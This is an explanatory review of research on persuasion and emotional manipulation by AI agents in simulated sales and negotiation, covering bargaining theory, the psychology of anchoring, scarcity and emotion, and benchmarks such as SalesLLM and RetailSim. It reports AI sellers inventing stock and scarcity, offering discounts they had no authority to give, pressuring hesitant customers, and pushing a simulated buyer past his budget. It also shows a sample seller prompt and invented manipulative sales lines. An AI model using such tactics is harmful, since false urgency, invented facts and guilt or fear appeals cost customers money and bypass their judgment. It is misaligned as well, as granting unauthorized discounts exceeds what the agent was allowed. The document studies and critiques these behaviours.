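# Persuasion and Emotional Manipulation by AI Agents in Simulated Sales and Negotiation

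## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and bargaining

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can buy, sell and haggle over prices. A business gives the model a role, a goal and some private information, and the model conducts the conversation by itself over many turns. Researchers call a model in this position an agent. The other party, called the counterpart, may be a person or another agent. Researchers study which tactics agents use, how much those tactics influence people, and when salesmanship becomes manipulation. Most of their vocabulary is older than language models and comes from philosophy, social psychology and the study of bargaining.

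In an invented example, a student writes to an online shop about a used laptop, and a selling agent quotes her $620. She says she is on a tight budget and offers $340. The agent replies that it knows how stressful the start of term can be and that it would love to see the laptop go to someone who needs it. It then falsely claims that another buyer is coming at six o'clock, so she will have to decide soon. They settle on $480.

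The $620 is an anchor, an early number that pulls later ones towards it. The remark about the start of term expresses empathy. The claim about a buyer at six o'clock is false scarcity, an untrue claim that stock or time is running out. It also uses some social proof, because another person's interest suggests that the laptop is worth having.

### What the two sides divide

Each side of a negotiation has a reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. Suppose the shop will not go below $400 and the student will not go above $500. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the $100 gap is the surplus. At a price p, the shop gains p − 400 and the student gains 500 − p, and these gains always add up to $100. At $480 the shop gets $80 of the surplus and the student gets $20, while at $450 they would split it evenly. If the student's limit were $380, there would be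 no surplus, and walking away would be the right result for both.

Inside that range, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, but both prefer a deal to none. Neither knows the other's limit. A student who knew that the shop would take $400 would have little reason to pay $480, so much of haggling is guessing the other side's reservation price while hiding one's own. The tactics in the laptop sale work largely, though not only, by influencing that guess.

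The agent's side of the bargain comes from its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before the first message. Customers do not normally see it. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) used fairly typical prompts in *Deal Me Maybe*, a study of agents haggling over consumer products. Each prompt describes the role and the product, sets a goal, imposes limits and lays down rules of conduct. The seller is told to get the highest price it can without going below wholesale cost or revealing that cost. The buyer's instructions mirror this, with a secret budget in place of the secret cost. Some prompts also tell the agent to display an emotion, which Luca and colleagues treat purely as an instruction, without assuming the model feels anything.

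A selling agent has no money of its own at stake, but it shares the shop's goal, and a higher price costs the customer as much as it earns the shop. A warm tone can make this conflict of interest easier to forget.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides it by how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when she examines them. If the agent had told the student that the laptop's battery was new and shown her the receipt, she could have checked the claim and decided how much it mattered. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting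 the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a type of manipulation.

Coercion and nudging are distinct from manipulation. Coercion removes options by force, as when a shop keeps a customer's deposit until she agrees to pay more. Nudging changes how a choice is arranged, as when a checkout page has the extended warranty already ticked but lets her untick it. Whether some nudges are also manipulative has long been disputed.

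So is the definition of manipulation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, but a loose reading would include dressing up for a job interview. The second treats manipulation as trickery that leads a person into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misdirected attention or an emotion that does not fit the situation. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, which the target usually recognizes. The buyer at six o'clock uses both trickery and pressure, since the student acquires a false belief and a reason to hurry. The DeepMind wording covers trickery well but fits open pressure less well, because a tenth reminder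 can wear a customer down without misleading her.

Whether a claim of scarcity is information or manipulation depends on whether it is true, so nobody can classify it from the transcript alone without knowing the shop's actual situation. Suppose the agent tells the student that another buyer has offered $470. If the offer is real, the shop can get $470 elsewhere, so its reservation price is $470 and the surplus has shrunk to $30. The student needs to know this, and the agent is giving her a reason by telling her. If the agent invented the buyer and the offer, the same sentence leads her to bargain as though the range ran from $470 to $500, when it actually runs from $400 to $500.

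Empathy is harder to classify than a claim about stock, which can be checked. A shopkeeper might remark on the stress of the start of term because he feels for the student or because customers who feel understood haggle less, and he may use the same words in both cases. Several of the philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy consider the speaker's state of mind as well as the words. Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion exclude appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share, and Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator presents bad reasons as good ones, knowing them to be bad. These tests are hard to apply to a language model, since nobody can say with confidence what it would mean for the model to share a feeling or fake it. Michael Klenk's account may be easier to apply. He holds that a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether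 it shows the target any reason to do as the manipulator wishes. One can at least ask the operator whether they prompted the model to show sympathy because it helps customers explain what they need or because it closes sales.

The $620 opening is the mildest of the three moves. It asserts nothing false, and the student presumably knows that sellers start high, as most people who haggle do. Somebody has to name the first number, but the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse exploiting it on purpose. The encyclopedia's reply to a similar defence of nudges is the example of a man who, on a subway car so crowded that people can't avoid bumping into each other, times his bump so that a rival for a job falls out through the closing door. Still, a steep first price that the buyer expects seems closer to hard bargaining than to manipulation, unless the agent supports it with invented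 facts about what such laptops sell for.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is in the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's ability to decide for herself, so on their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leads her to a belief or action that goes against her interests. A student who isn't swayed by the story about six o'clock and pays $450 has suffered only process harm. One who would have held out for $450 but pays $480 because of the story has also suffered outcome harm, a loss of $30. Researchers approximate process harm by counting manipulative cues in the agent's messages, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Legal definitions tend to put more weight on outcomes.

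### Why the tactics work on people

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, which did not involve bargaining, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. A later theory, selective accessibility, is that the anchor brings to mind information consistent with it. On this theory, a buyer who hears $620 starts thinking about the laptop's fast processor and forgets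 the scratched lid.

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an opening price may reflect something the seller knows, so some of its influence could be a sensible response to information. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (2025), combined 374 effects from 90 studies of human negotiators and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement. Negotiators who made ambitious first offers did better than those who made moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large difference for social psychology. They also reached fewer deals and left their counterparts less satisfied, both by about 0.4 standard deviations. The figure for lost deals rests on only 13 effects because many studies excluded failed negotiations, which may make ambitious offers look better than they are. First offers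 had the most influence when the parties bargained over a single issue such as price, and less as the number of issues grew.

In the laptop example, meeting halfway between the shop's opening price of $620 and the student's counteroffer of $340 gives $480. If the shop had opened at $560 and she had still countered with $340, meeting halfway would have given $450. The extra $60 on the opening price was therefore worth $30 to the shop even if it didn't change her counteroffer, and the research suggests it would have raised her counteroffer too.

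A negotiator can defend against the influence of an opponent's first offer. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, found that the advantage of going first disappeared when the other negotiator concentrated on her own target price, the opponent's reservation price or the opponent's alternatives to a deal. The last two depend on her beliefs about the seller, which a seller distorts by inventing another buyer.

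The psychologist Robert Cialdini observed marketers, fundraisers and salespeople at work and concluded that most of their techniques rested on six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation (which he elsewhere calls social proof), liking, authority and scarcity. *Turning Persuasion from an Art into a Science* presents these as general human tendencies that make people more likely to agree to a request. Social proof means that "when we are unsure, we look to similar others" for the correct action, according to the description of his book *Influence* on Barnes & Noble. Scarcity and social proof are mostly sound shortcuts, because things that sell out are often good and a crowd often knows something. Because people have good reason to rely on them, false claims of scarcity or popularity can do damage. The list began as a record of what sellers believe works, but later studies found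 the principles operating in ordinary settings such as Tupperware parties.

Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2010), in *An interpersonal approach to emotion in social decision making*, argue that negotiators read the other side's emotions as evidence because they seldom know what it wants or would accept. In this "emotions as social information" model, anger suggests a tough party close to its limit, while happiness suggests one that is content and might give more. People can also catch emotions from each other. The model predicts that this matters more when people see the situation as cooperative, and that inference matters more when they see it as competitive.

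*Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004) tested the two routes against each other in an experiment. In it, 128 students sold a consignment of mobile phones, bargaining over price, warranty and service contract with a buyer they believed was another student. The buyer was a computer that made everyone the same offers. Between rounds, the students read what they thought were the buyer's private intentions, which included a line such as "this offer makes me really angry", a happy equivalent or no emotion. Over six rounds, they gave up 210 points to the angry buyer, 173 to the neutral one and 122 to the happy one. Students facing the angry buyer did report feeling angrier, but if emotions worked mainly by contagion, they should also have been more stubborn.

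Anger has limits as a tactic. Van Kleef and colleagues describe later work in which people conceded less when the anger was aimed at them personally instead of at their offer, and shut angry parties out of a coalition when they could. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that the well-known studies of anger and concessions gave participants no way to end the negotiation without a deal, so these studies can measure how much people concede to an angry counterpart when they can't leave, but not how many would have left.

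The effect of sadness depends even more on the relationship. *Weep and get more* (Sinaceur, Kopelman and colleagues, 2015) reports three face-to-face experiments in which negotiators conceded more to a sad counterpart only when they had some reason for concern, for instance because the counterpart seemed weak, they expected to meet again, or they saw the relationship as collaborative. This may partly explain the effect of the selling agent's empathy, which invites the student to treat a contest over $100 as a joint effort. People who see a negotiation that way are more trusting and more willing to concede.

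Sincerity, or at least the appearance of it, also matters. *Emotional Leadership Can Have a Silver Lining in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, advises against inventing sob stories, both on ethical grounds and because false emotions have proved less effective than genuine ones. False emotions are presumably less effective only when the other side notices they are false. Van Kleef's students conceded to anger even though the lines they were reading came from a computer.

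## How simulated sales and negotiations are built

Van Kleef's students bargained with a computer that followed a fixed script. In current simulations, a language model writes the messages on each side. An ordinary program passes them back and forth, tracks the price and ends the conversation.

### One negotiation, step by step

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, designed a price negotiation that Luca and colleagues later adapted for their study of emotions. The negotiation starts from a product sheet, such as one for a Toyota Camry that gives a retail price of $26,995, a wholesale cost of $21,596 and a short description of the car. Both agents see the description and the retail price, but only the seller sees the wholesale cost. That cost and the buyer's secret budget serve as the reservation prices.

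Zhu and colleagues gave the buyer five budgets for each product: 20% above the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 20% below the wholesale cost. For the Camry, the budgets run from $32,394 to about $17,277. A buyer with the largest budget has more than it should ever need, because it can see the retail price. With a budget equal to the wholesale cost, only one price suits both sides, and with the smallest budget none does. The researchers included the smallest budget to see whether the agents would walk away. Luca and colleagues kept only the largest and smallest budgets, so half of their negotiations should end without a deal.

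Each agent then receives its system prompt. For the laptop sale, the seller's might read:

> You work for an online shop and are selling a used laptop listed at $620. It has a fast processor, a new battery and a scratched lid. Get the highest price you can. Never go below $400, and never reveal that figure. Write one short message at a time, in the tone of a friendly shop assistant, and keep your plans to yourself. If the customer cannot pay at least $400, turn the offer down.

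The buyer's prompt would mirror this one, with a limit of $500. The program doesn't enforce either limit, so an agent that loses track of its instructions can overspend or sell at a loss, as some agents in both studies did.

The buyer writes first and asks whether the price is flexible. The seller offers $560, plus a case for $30, and the buyer counters with $440. Two other models then read these messages. One, the analyst, extracts the seller's current price for the product itself, so it should return $560 and ignore the case. If the seller names no price, Luca and colleagues carry the last one forward. The other model, the judge, labels the buyer's reply as accepting, rejecting or continuing. Here the label is "continue", so a new round begins. Some rounds later, the seller comes down to $480 and the buyer agrees. The judge labels the reply as acceptance, and the program stops and records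 a sale at $480. A clear refusal also ends the negotiation. If neither happens within 30 rounds, Zhu and colleagues' program ends the conversation and counts it as a failure.

In this design only the buyer can close a deal, so if the seller agrees to $440, the buyer still has to confirm. Luca and colleagues think this partly explains why the emotions they gave to buyers affected the deal rate more than those they gave to sellers.

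The helper models can also misread a message. For example, "I'd take it at $470" contains both a yes and a new price, and a judge that labelled it as acceptance would record a sale at $480 that the buyer never agreed to. In an appendix table, Luca and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human annotators 72% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the emotion. Their main text gives nearly the same range for how often people recognized the emotion an agent was meant to show, so one of the two descriptions may be mistaken. If the table is right, the judge's errors are common enough to hide small differences in deal rates.

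Zhu and colleagues told their seller to use effective strategies and stay above wholesale cost, but not to be truthful. Neither helper model would detect a lie. If the seller invented another buyer who was coming at six o'clock, the analyst would find no price to extract, and the judge would check only whether the customer said yes. Such a claim would be easier to check than in a real shop, because the product sheet contains all the facts about the seller's situation. It lists no stock level or other customers, so a seller that mentions either has made it up.

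### Where the scenarios come from

Before language models could negotiate from instructions alone, researchers needed records of human negotiations. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced CraigslistBargain, a dataset of 6,682 conversations of about nine turns each. Paid crowd workers played the buyers and sellers, using 1,402 listings from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site. Both players saw the listing price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. In one conversation, a ten-year-old television listed at $275 sells for $225 with free delivery, when the buyer's target was $192. In an earlier dataset, people divided up hats, books and balls, and their conversations contained little besides offers.

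He and colleagues encouraged the workers to embellish, and one buyer asked for a lower price because the item was for a very sick mother and caring for her meant taking leave from work. The story was probably invented, since the workers were playing parts. A model trained on such conversations learns to use sob stories as an ordinary part of haggling.

The dataset was used to train bots much weaker than today's models. He and colleagues' own system reduced each message to a simple move, such as an offer of $150, chose a move in reply and then looked up a suitable sentence. It recognized agreement by searching for words like "great" and "deal", a job that later simulations give to the judge. One version learned by trial and error to get the best price. The researchers scored a failed negotiation at −1, the same score a seller got for selling at the buyer's target price.

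The Craigslist sellers had no private cost, so the surplus available to divide can't be calculated. Later product sets include a cost for each item. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 real vehicles, electronic devices and properties with their retail prices, and Luca and colleagues added 250 frequently bought items such as groceries and office supplies. Prices range from about $6 to $12.5 million. Wholesale costs are seldom public, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate them from the retail price and specifications. The Camry's estimated cost is exactly 80% of its retail price, which looks more like a rule of thumb than knowledge of the car trade. Relying on such estimates matters little when researchers compare agents on the same products, but it makes the dollar profits in these studies a poor guide to real ones.

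### Selling at a fixed price

In a sales simulation, the price is often fixed and the customer may not want the product. Researchers give the customer a disposition instead of a reservation price, and test whether the seller can persuade the customer to buy.

*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SalesLLM, a large benchmark, or standard set of test conversations. Most of the researchers work at Bairong, a company whose marketing and wealth-management staff helped with the design. A language model wrote up 10,074 consumer products from Amazon descriptions and derived 20,000 financial products from 300 real ones. Each product became a script with a customer of a given age, occupation and city, and a model filled in the customer's motives and worries. In one script, a mechanical engineer in Luoyang who is saving for retirement hears about a fixed deposit paying up to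 4%. The researchers selected 1,805 scenarios for testing from these 30,074 scripts, 1,000 in Chinese and 805 in English. Each conversation lasts up to 20 rounds.

The customer has one of five levels of resistance, which differ only in one passage of the customer's prompt. That passage states a numerical inclination to buy and describes an attitude. The scores below are averages over six models acting as the seller.

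| Level | Stated inclination to buy | Customer's attitude | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | Motivated, with a flexible budget | 6.79 |
| Medium | 0.50 | Has concerns that reasonable evidence can settle | 6.22 |
| Hard | 0.20 | Skeptical and price-sensitive | 5.45 |
| Very hard | 0.10 | Demands detailed proof and tends to postpone | 5.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | Looks for reasons to disqualify the seller | 4.98 |

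The researchers write reluctance into the customer's prompt and then score how willing the customer is to buy, so the falling scores might simply reflect the prompt. Su and colleagues checked about 2,000 conversations and found that the average inclination written into the prompts was nearly the same for customers who bought (0.33) and those who did not (0.31). This is a reasonable answer to the concern, but it also suggests that the stated inclination had little to do with who bought, which is a problem for a setting meant to control resistance.

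A general-purpose chatbot playing a customer writes oddly long, formal replies and sometimes starts pitching the product itself, a failure known as role inversion. Su and colleagues therefore trained a customer simulator, CustomerLM, from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They used more than 8,000 sales conversations involving people, then 268 pairs of faulty and corrected customer replies. GPT-4o flagged role inversion in 8.8% of CustomerLM's turns and 17.44% of its own. Two other simulators did worse than GPT-4o. The training conversations all concerned securities, bank products and funds, so CustomerLM's behavior is based on customers hearing financial pitches even when it plays someone shopping for a vacuum cleaner.

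Each conversation receives two marks out of ten, and the final score is their average. The first mark comes from a classifier, a small language model that Su and colleagues trained on 19,178 real marketing conversations labelled by experts. It sorts the customer's final attitude into five levels: insulting (2), perfunctory (4), no intention of buying (6), interested (8) and clearly intending to buy (10). The classifier matched the experts' labels about 93% of the time, compared with about 69% for GPT-4o, or 80% when GPT-4o was given worked examples. The second mark comes from an LLM judge, which rates how far the seller moved the sale along. The rating depends on whether the customer expressed a commitment, agreed to a specific next step, revealed useful facts such as a budget, and dropped any objections.

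The combined score correlated at 0.86 with ratings that eight company employees gave to 2,000 conversations, so it tracks what people in the trade consider good selling. The scale is rather generous, though, because a seller still gets a 6 on the first mark when the customer politely declines. This helps explain why most averages fall between 5 and 7.

The human baseline comes from salespeople with at least a year's experience, who typed in Chinese to a customer played by GPT-4o and averaged 6.33. Five of the fifteen models scored higher with the same customer, and DeepSeek-Chat and GLM-4.6 scored highest at 6.74. Su and colleagues describe this as parity with junior to intermediate salespeople and make no claim about experts. The comparison is narrow because the salespeople never faced CustomerLM, and the models' ranking changes considerably when CustomerLM replaces GPT-4o as the customer.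 The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well sell better.

### Stubborn customers and whole transactions

Teja, Reddy and colleagues (2026) focus more on the customer in *SmartSalesBench*. Working at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, they wrote twelve smartphone buyers, each with a budget, a reason for resisting, an underlying fear and an argument that will start to win them over. For example, a loyal Apple user fears losing the connections between her devices, and becomes more receptive when the seller shows that a Samsung phone has the features she relies on. LLM judges score how well each customer's replies keep up the assigned resistance, so that sales the seller had to work for can be distinguished from those where the customer simply gave in.

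They also varied the maximum number of turns. Across four small models, 16.1% of conversations ended in a purchase with a limit of five turns, 44.4% with ten and 42.6% with twenty. Raising the limit from five to ten therefore helped sellers, but raising it to twenty brought no further gain. The absolute rates are much less informative. In the ten-turn test, they ranged from 24.2% when Llama 3.1 8B generated the conversations to 72.6% when Phi-3.5-mini did, which probably reflects compliant customers as much as skilful sellers. The reported rates of role inversion don't help separate the two explanations, because Phi-3.5-mini's rate is 0.34% in one table and 13.39% in another.

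*What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents RetailSim, which simulates a purchase from the first pitch to the product review. The seller first draws up a four-part strategy: which customers to address besides the obvious ones, how to justify the price, why to buy now, and how to answer two likely objections. The researchers derived these parts from seven scripts supplied by a large retail company. The seller then writes a one- to two-minute script for a home-shopping broadcast. After the broadcast, the customer asks questions and decides whether to buy and how many. A customer who buys the product later contacts the seller about a problem, such as a damaged parcel, and writes a review. One run costs between a fifth of a cent and 20 cents, depending on the model, so a shop could test many pitches cheaply.

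Planning the strategy separately lets researchers change it and observe the effects on what follows. The two models that Choi and colleagues tested earned an average of $6,288 over the product set with no guidance on strategy, and $6,701, about 7% more, with all four parts of the strategy in their instructions. In the intermediate conditions, the researchers supplied only some of the parts, chosen at random for each product, so the results don't show whether urgency in particular caused the gain.

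Choi and colleagues also gave each seller and buyer a personality. A seller could be assertive or passive, friendly or reserved, and rational or emotional. They prompted the emotional seller to appeal to the customer's desires and hopes and to leave out technical details. Researchers can therefore switch emotional selling on or off without changing the product.

### What the scores reward

In all of these simulations, a seller does best by closing the sale or getting a high price, and none of them penalizes manipulation as such. SalesLLM has the most explicit safeguards. It instructs sellers not to invent facts and to admit when a product is a poor fit, and its LLM judge marks them down for over-promising. But the judge gives credit based on the customer's replies, and a false claim that the customer believes can produce the same replies as a true one. Su and colleagues found that sellers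 sometimes offered discounts they had no authority to give, and list this among the benchmark's limitations. In a sample conversation about running shoes, DeepSeek-Chat assures the customer that the right size is in stock, although the customer has not mentioned a size, and asks whether to place the order. The conversation scored 8.5, and Su and colleagues describe the seller's plausible additions as "beneficial hallucinations".

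Pressure does lower the seller's score in SalesLLM when it annoys the customer. In a test of follow-up messages, a customer unsure about a fitness tracker had ended the first conversation by promising to think about it. The seller then offered a 20% discount for that week only, told stories of hesitant customers who ended up happy, and warned that stock was limited. The customer, played by CustomerLM, told it to stop messaging, and the score fell from 4.74 to 3.80. Su and colleagues note that GPT-4o tends to respond politely to such pressure when it plays the customer, which hides this effect. The seller lost points because the tactics failed, and the same three claims would have raised the score if they had produced a sale, whether or not they were true.

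Teja and colleagues come closest to measuring pressure directly. They rate each of their five sellers for sales pressure, with the highest rating going to a store manager who relies on authority and urgency. They also log a Sales Pressure Index for every conversation, but have not yet reported the results. They wrote some customers so that exploiting a weakness is the correct move. Rahul, for example, is afraid that his friends will judge him for buying the wrong brand. The seller is meant to persuade him through social proof, and he softens when offered evidence that his friends use Samsung.

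Rahul also has a hard limit of 15,000 rupees, and the cheapest phone costs 17,999. Only the store manager can offer a discount large enough to bring it within that limit. The five least successful pairings of seller and customer all involved a different customer, a business owner. The best of those five still ended in a sale 21.7% of the time, so every seller must have sold to Rahul at least that often. Unless a trade-in made up the difference, the four sellers other than the manager were persuading him to exceed his limit. The program counted these sales as successes because it detects a purchase from phrases of agreement and does not compare the price with the budget.

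In RetailSim, Choi and colleagues forbid the seller to invent stock counts, warranty terms or competitors' prices. But they also tell it to close by making the buyer feel that this is a rare opportunity, even though the product information may not support that. A seller can follow both instructions by implying scarcity without stating it, which a check for false facts would miss.

Refunds partly check overselling, since a customer who feels misled can send the product back. As a seller, Qwen3-235B closed 86.5% of its sales and had 29.9% of them refunded, while GPT-oss-120B closed 74.3% and had 18.2% refunded. GPT-oss-120B still earned more net revenue in fashion and home goods, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its more accurate pitches. This explanation is hard to confirm because the researchers assign each product's problem in advance, so a customer may complain that an item was "not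 as described" however the seller described it. The selling agent also handles the complaints and can refuse refunds, so a low refund rate may come from honest pitches or from refusing refunds.

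## How outcomes, emotions and manipulation are measured

As with refund rates, even the simplest scores in these simulations can have more than one explanation. These scores record whether the two sides made a deal and at what price.

### Deals and prices

Suppose a seller lists a pair of headphones at $200. Its target, the price it hopes to get, is $200, but it would accept $130, which is what the headphones cost it. The buyer's target is $100, but it would pay up to $170. The gap between their limits leaves a surplus of $40. Over three rounds the seller lowers its price to $180, then $165, then $150, and the buyer accepts.

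| Measure | Formula | This sale |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | deals ÷ negotiations | 1 ÷ 1 |
| Buyer's price reduction | (list price − final price) ÷ list price | 50/200 = 25% |
| Seller's markup | (final price − cost) ÷ cost | 20/130 = 15% |
| Concession slope | (first price − final price) ÷ rounds | 50/3 = $16.67 a round |
| Seller's utility | (final price − seller's minimum) ÷ (seller's target − seller's minimum) | 20/70 = 0.29 |
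| Buyer's utility | (buyer's maximum − final price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − buyer's target) | 20/70 = 0.29 |

Luca and colleagues use the first four measures. The utility formulas come from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of sellers that open with a high price. Utility is 0 for a party that settles at its limit and 1 for a party that reaches its target. In this example, each $7 increase in the price moves 0.1 of utility from the buyer to the seller, and the two utilities always add up to 0.57. At $200, the seller would score 1 and the buyer −0.43.

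Takenami and colleagues took their products and target prices from CraigslistBargain. The dataset contains no reservation prices, so they set these by dividing the gap between the buyer's and seller's targets in the proportions 3:4:3. Targets of $100 and $200, for example, give reservation prices of $130 and $170. The agents never saw the reservation prices. The prompt gave the buyer a target and allowed it to pay more for a really good item, so a buyer with negative utility has not necessarily disobeyed its instructions.

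Utility also exaggerates small price differences on cheap goods. One product, a stool, had targets of $15 and $13, which by the same rule give limits of $14.40 and $13.60. A $1 change in its price changes each side's utility by 0.71, compared with 0.014 for the headphones. When utility is averaged over many products, a small overpayment on a stool can therefore count for more than a large one on a car.

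The concession slope is a crude measure because it depends only on the first and last prices. Luca and colleagues define it as the average price change per round, so the prices in between cancel out. A seller that held at $200 for two rounds and dropped to $150 in the third would get the same $16.67 as one that came down steadily. To compare products of different value, they also report the slope as a share of the retail price. Their figures for all five models imply the same divisor, about $1.5 million, so they seem to have divided the average slope in dollars by a single average price, which would give houses far more weight than groceries.

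A higher deal rate is not always better either, since half of the negotiations in that study had no price that suited both sides. Luca and colleagues therefore count deals that break a limit. They call these deals relatively rare, but their formula divides by all negotiations, including the failed ones. DeepSeek-R1 made over-budget deals in 1.80% of its negotiations and closed about 9% overall. If they applied the formula as written, roughly a fifth of the model's deals were over budget.

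The most serious problem is that average prices usually cover only completed deals. Suppose the headphone seller tries two approaches, each on ten buyers like the one above. A gentle approach produces nine sales at $150, and a tough one produces three at $165. The tough approach has the higher average price and the higher average seller utility, 0.50 against 0.29. Yet the gentle approach earns $180 above cost in total, and the tough one only $105. Scoring each failed negotiation as zero utility corrects this. Zero is the right score because a party that walks away is about as well off as one that trades at its limit. The seller's average utility per attempt is then 0.26 for the gentle approach and 0.15 for the tough one.

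Counting failed negotiations as zero discount reverses a comparison in *Deal Me Maybe*. Among closed deals, buyers instructed to act fearful got an average discount of 17.4%, and those instructed to act happy got 10.1%. But the fearful buyers closed 3.5% of their negotiations, while the happy ones closed 28.9%. With failed negotiations included, the average discount is 0.6% for fearful buyers and 2.9% for happy ones.

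The average sale price can rise even when no buyer pays more. If one buyer would pay $135 and another $155, the average is $145. If a false claim about a rival customer drives the first buyer away, the average rises to $155. Takenami and colleagues wrote their buyer's prompt to keep failed negotiations rare. This makes their prices easier to compare, but their simulation can provide little evidence about lost sales.

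Negotiators can also reach similar totals by bargaining differently, which only a record of their offers would show. In an experiment described in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), groups of people and groups of language models captured about the same total surplus. The models made cautious offers that their counterparts usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more offers rejected.

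### Satisfaction and hesitation

People want more from a negotiation than a good price. For Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, students, community members and professional negotiators listed what had mattered to them in negotiations of their own. Half of them mentioned nothing about the objective terms of the deal. From the answers the researchers developed a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, which has 16 questions in four groups:

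- Outcome: for example, whether the terms benefit the negotiator, and whether she feels she "lost".
- Self: whether she lost face, and whether she acted on her own principles.
- Process: whether the other side listened, and whether the negotiation was fair.
- Relationship: whether she trusts the other side and could deal with them again.

Negotiators answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and each group's score is the average of its four answers.

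People's ratings of how they feel about a negotiation help predict what they will do next. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) studied negotiations over two rounds. People who felt better after the first round got better results in the second, even after controlling for their economic results in the first. Their feelings also predicted whether they wanted to face the same counterpart again, while their economic results did not. Researchers testing AI help for human negotiators still rely on such ratings. The main outcome in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) is people's satisfaction with their agreement.

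Takenami and colleagues asked their buyer and seller agents the same 16 questions. In one negotiation over an apartment, a buyer played by GPT-4o settled at $2,150. When the seller had instructions to open high, the buyer settled at $2,450 but gave the process a better score, 6.0 instead of 5.25. A person might feel the same way after talking a seller down from $2,750, but the agent has no money to lose and will not remember the seller. Its answers are at best a prediction of what a person in the buyer's position would write, and testing that prediction requires asking people who have been through similar negotiations.

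The answers also depend on how researchers collect them. To check the answers, Takenami and colleagues gave the finished conversations back to the models and asked the questions five more times. The averages barely changed between repeats, but they differed from the original ones. GPT-4o sellers' average rating of their feelings about themselves, for example, rose from 5.21 to 6.22. In the original answers, GPT-4 sellers were more satisfied with the outcome when they had opened high (4.98 against 4.60). In the repeats they were slightly less satisfied (4.91 against 4.99), so the repeats did not reproduce one of the study's findings about satisfaction.

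The researchers suggest that a model reading an earlier conversation no longer gives a truly subjective judgment. But a language model answers from the text it is given on both occasions, so a difference in how the researchers presented that text seems a more likely cause.

Takenami and colleagues also make a small scoring error. They reverse the answers to the questions about losing and losing face by subtracting them from 7. On a scale from 1 to 7, they should subtract from 8, so that a 7 becomes a 1. The error lowers every outcome score and every self score by 0.25, but it doesn't affect comparisons between conditions.

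A questionnaire at the end cannot show when a customer began to hesitate. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, had a language model label individual customer messages instead. The conversations come from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent wrote to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Each message gets three labels:

- a stage (exploring, engaging, considering, deciding or resisting)
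- an emotion (positive, neutral, hesitant or negative)
- an obstacle, such as price, trust or timing, if there is one

The labelling model sees the conversation only up to the message in question, so it cannot use the ending as a clue.

Nobody has yet checked these labels against human judgment. Chen repeated part of the analysis with a labelling model from another company, and the main comparison held. The result is therefore less likely to come from one model's quirks, but both models could misread a message in the same way. For example, a parent who writes only "busy" is labelled "resisting" but may just be busy. The service's payment records show that the labels bear some relation to whether parents later bought. At the sampled points, 25.1% of messages from parents who never bought were labelled "resisting", compared with 16.0% of messages from parents who did.

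A simulated customer has no later behavior of this kind to check. If its prompt tells it to hesitate and the labelling model finds hesitation, the researchers have learned only that the customer followed its prompt. They can use the labels to compare how two selling agents affect the same simulated customer, but the labels are not evidence that a real customer would have felt uneasy.

### Coding manipulative cues

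Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues, which experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped them choose. The experts considered these cues the most important threats to people's ability to decide for themselves. The sales lines below are invented.

| Cue | What it involves | In a sales conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel she has acted badly, or would by doing nothing | "I've spent an hour helping you, and now you're leaving?" |
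| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or inventing one | "One accident without this warranty could ruin you." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad traits or blaming it unfairly | "Only cheapskates buy that brand." |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining trust in other people, institutions or the media | "You can't believe any of those reviews." |
| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's memory, judgment or abilities | "You must have misread the price." |
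| False promise | Holding out a reward that is very unlikely to come | "These will be worth double next year." |
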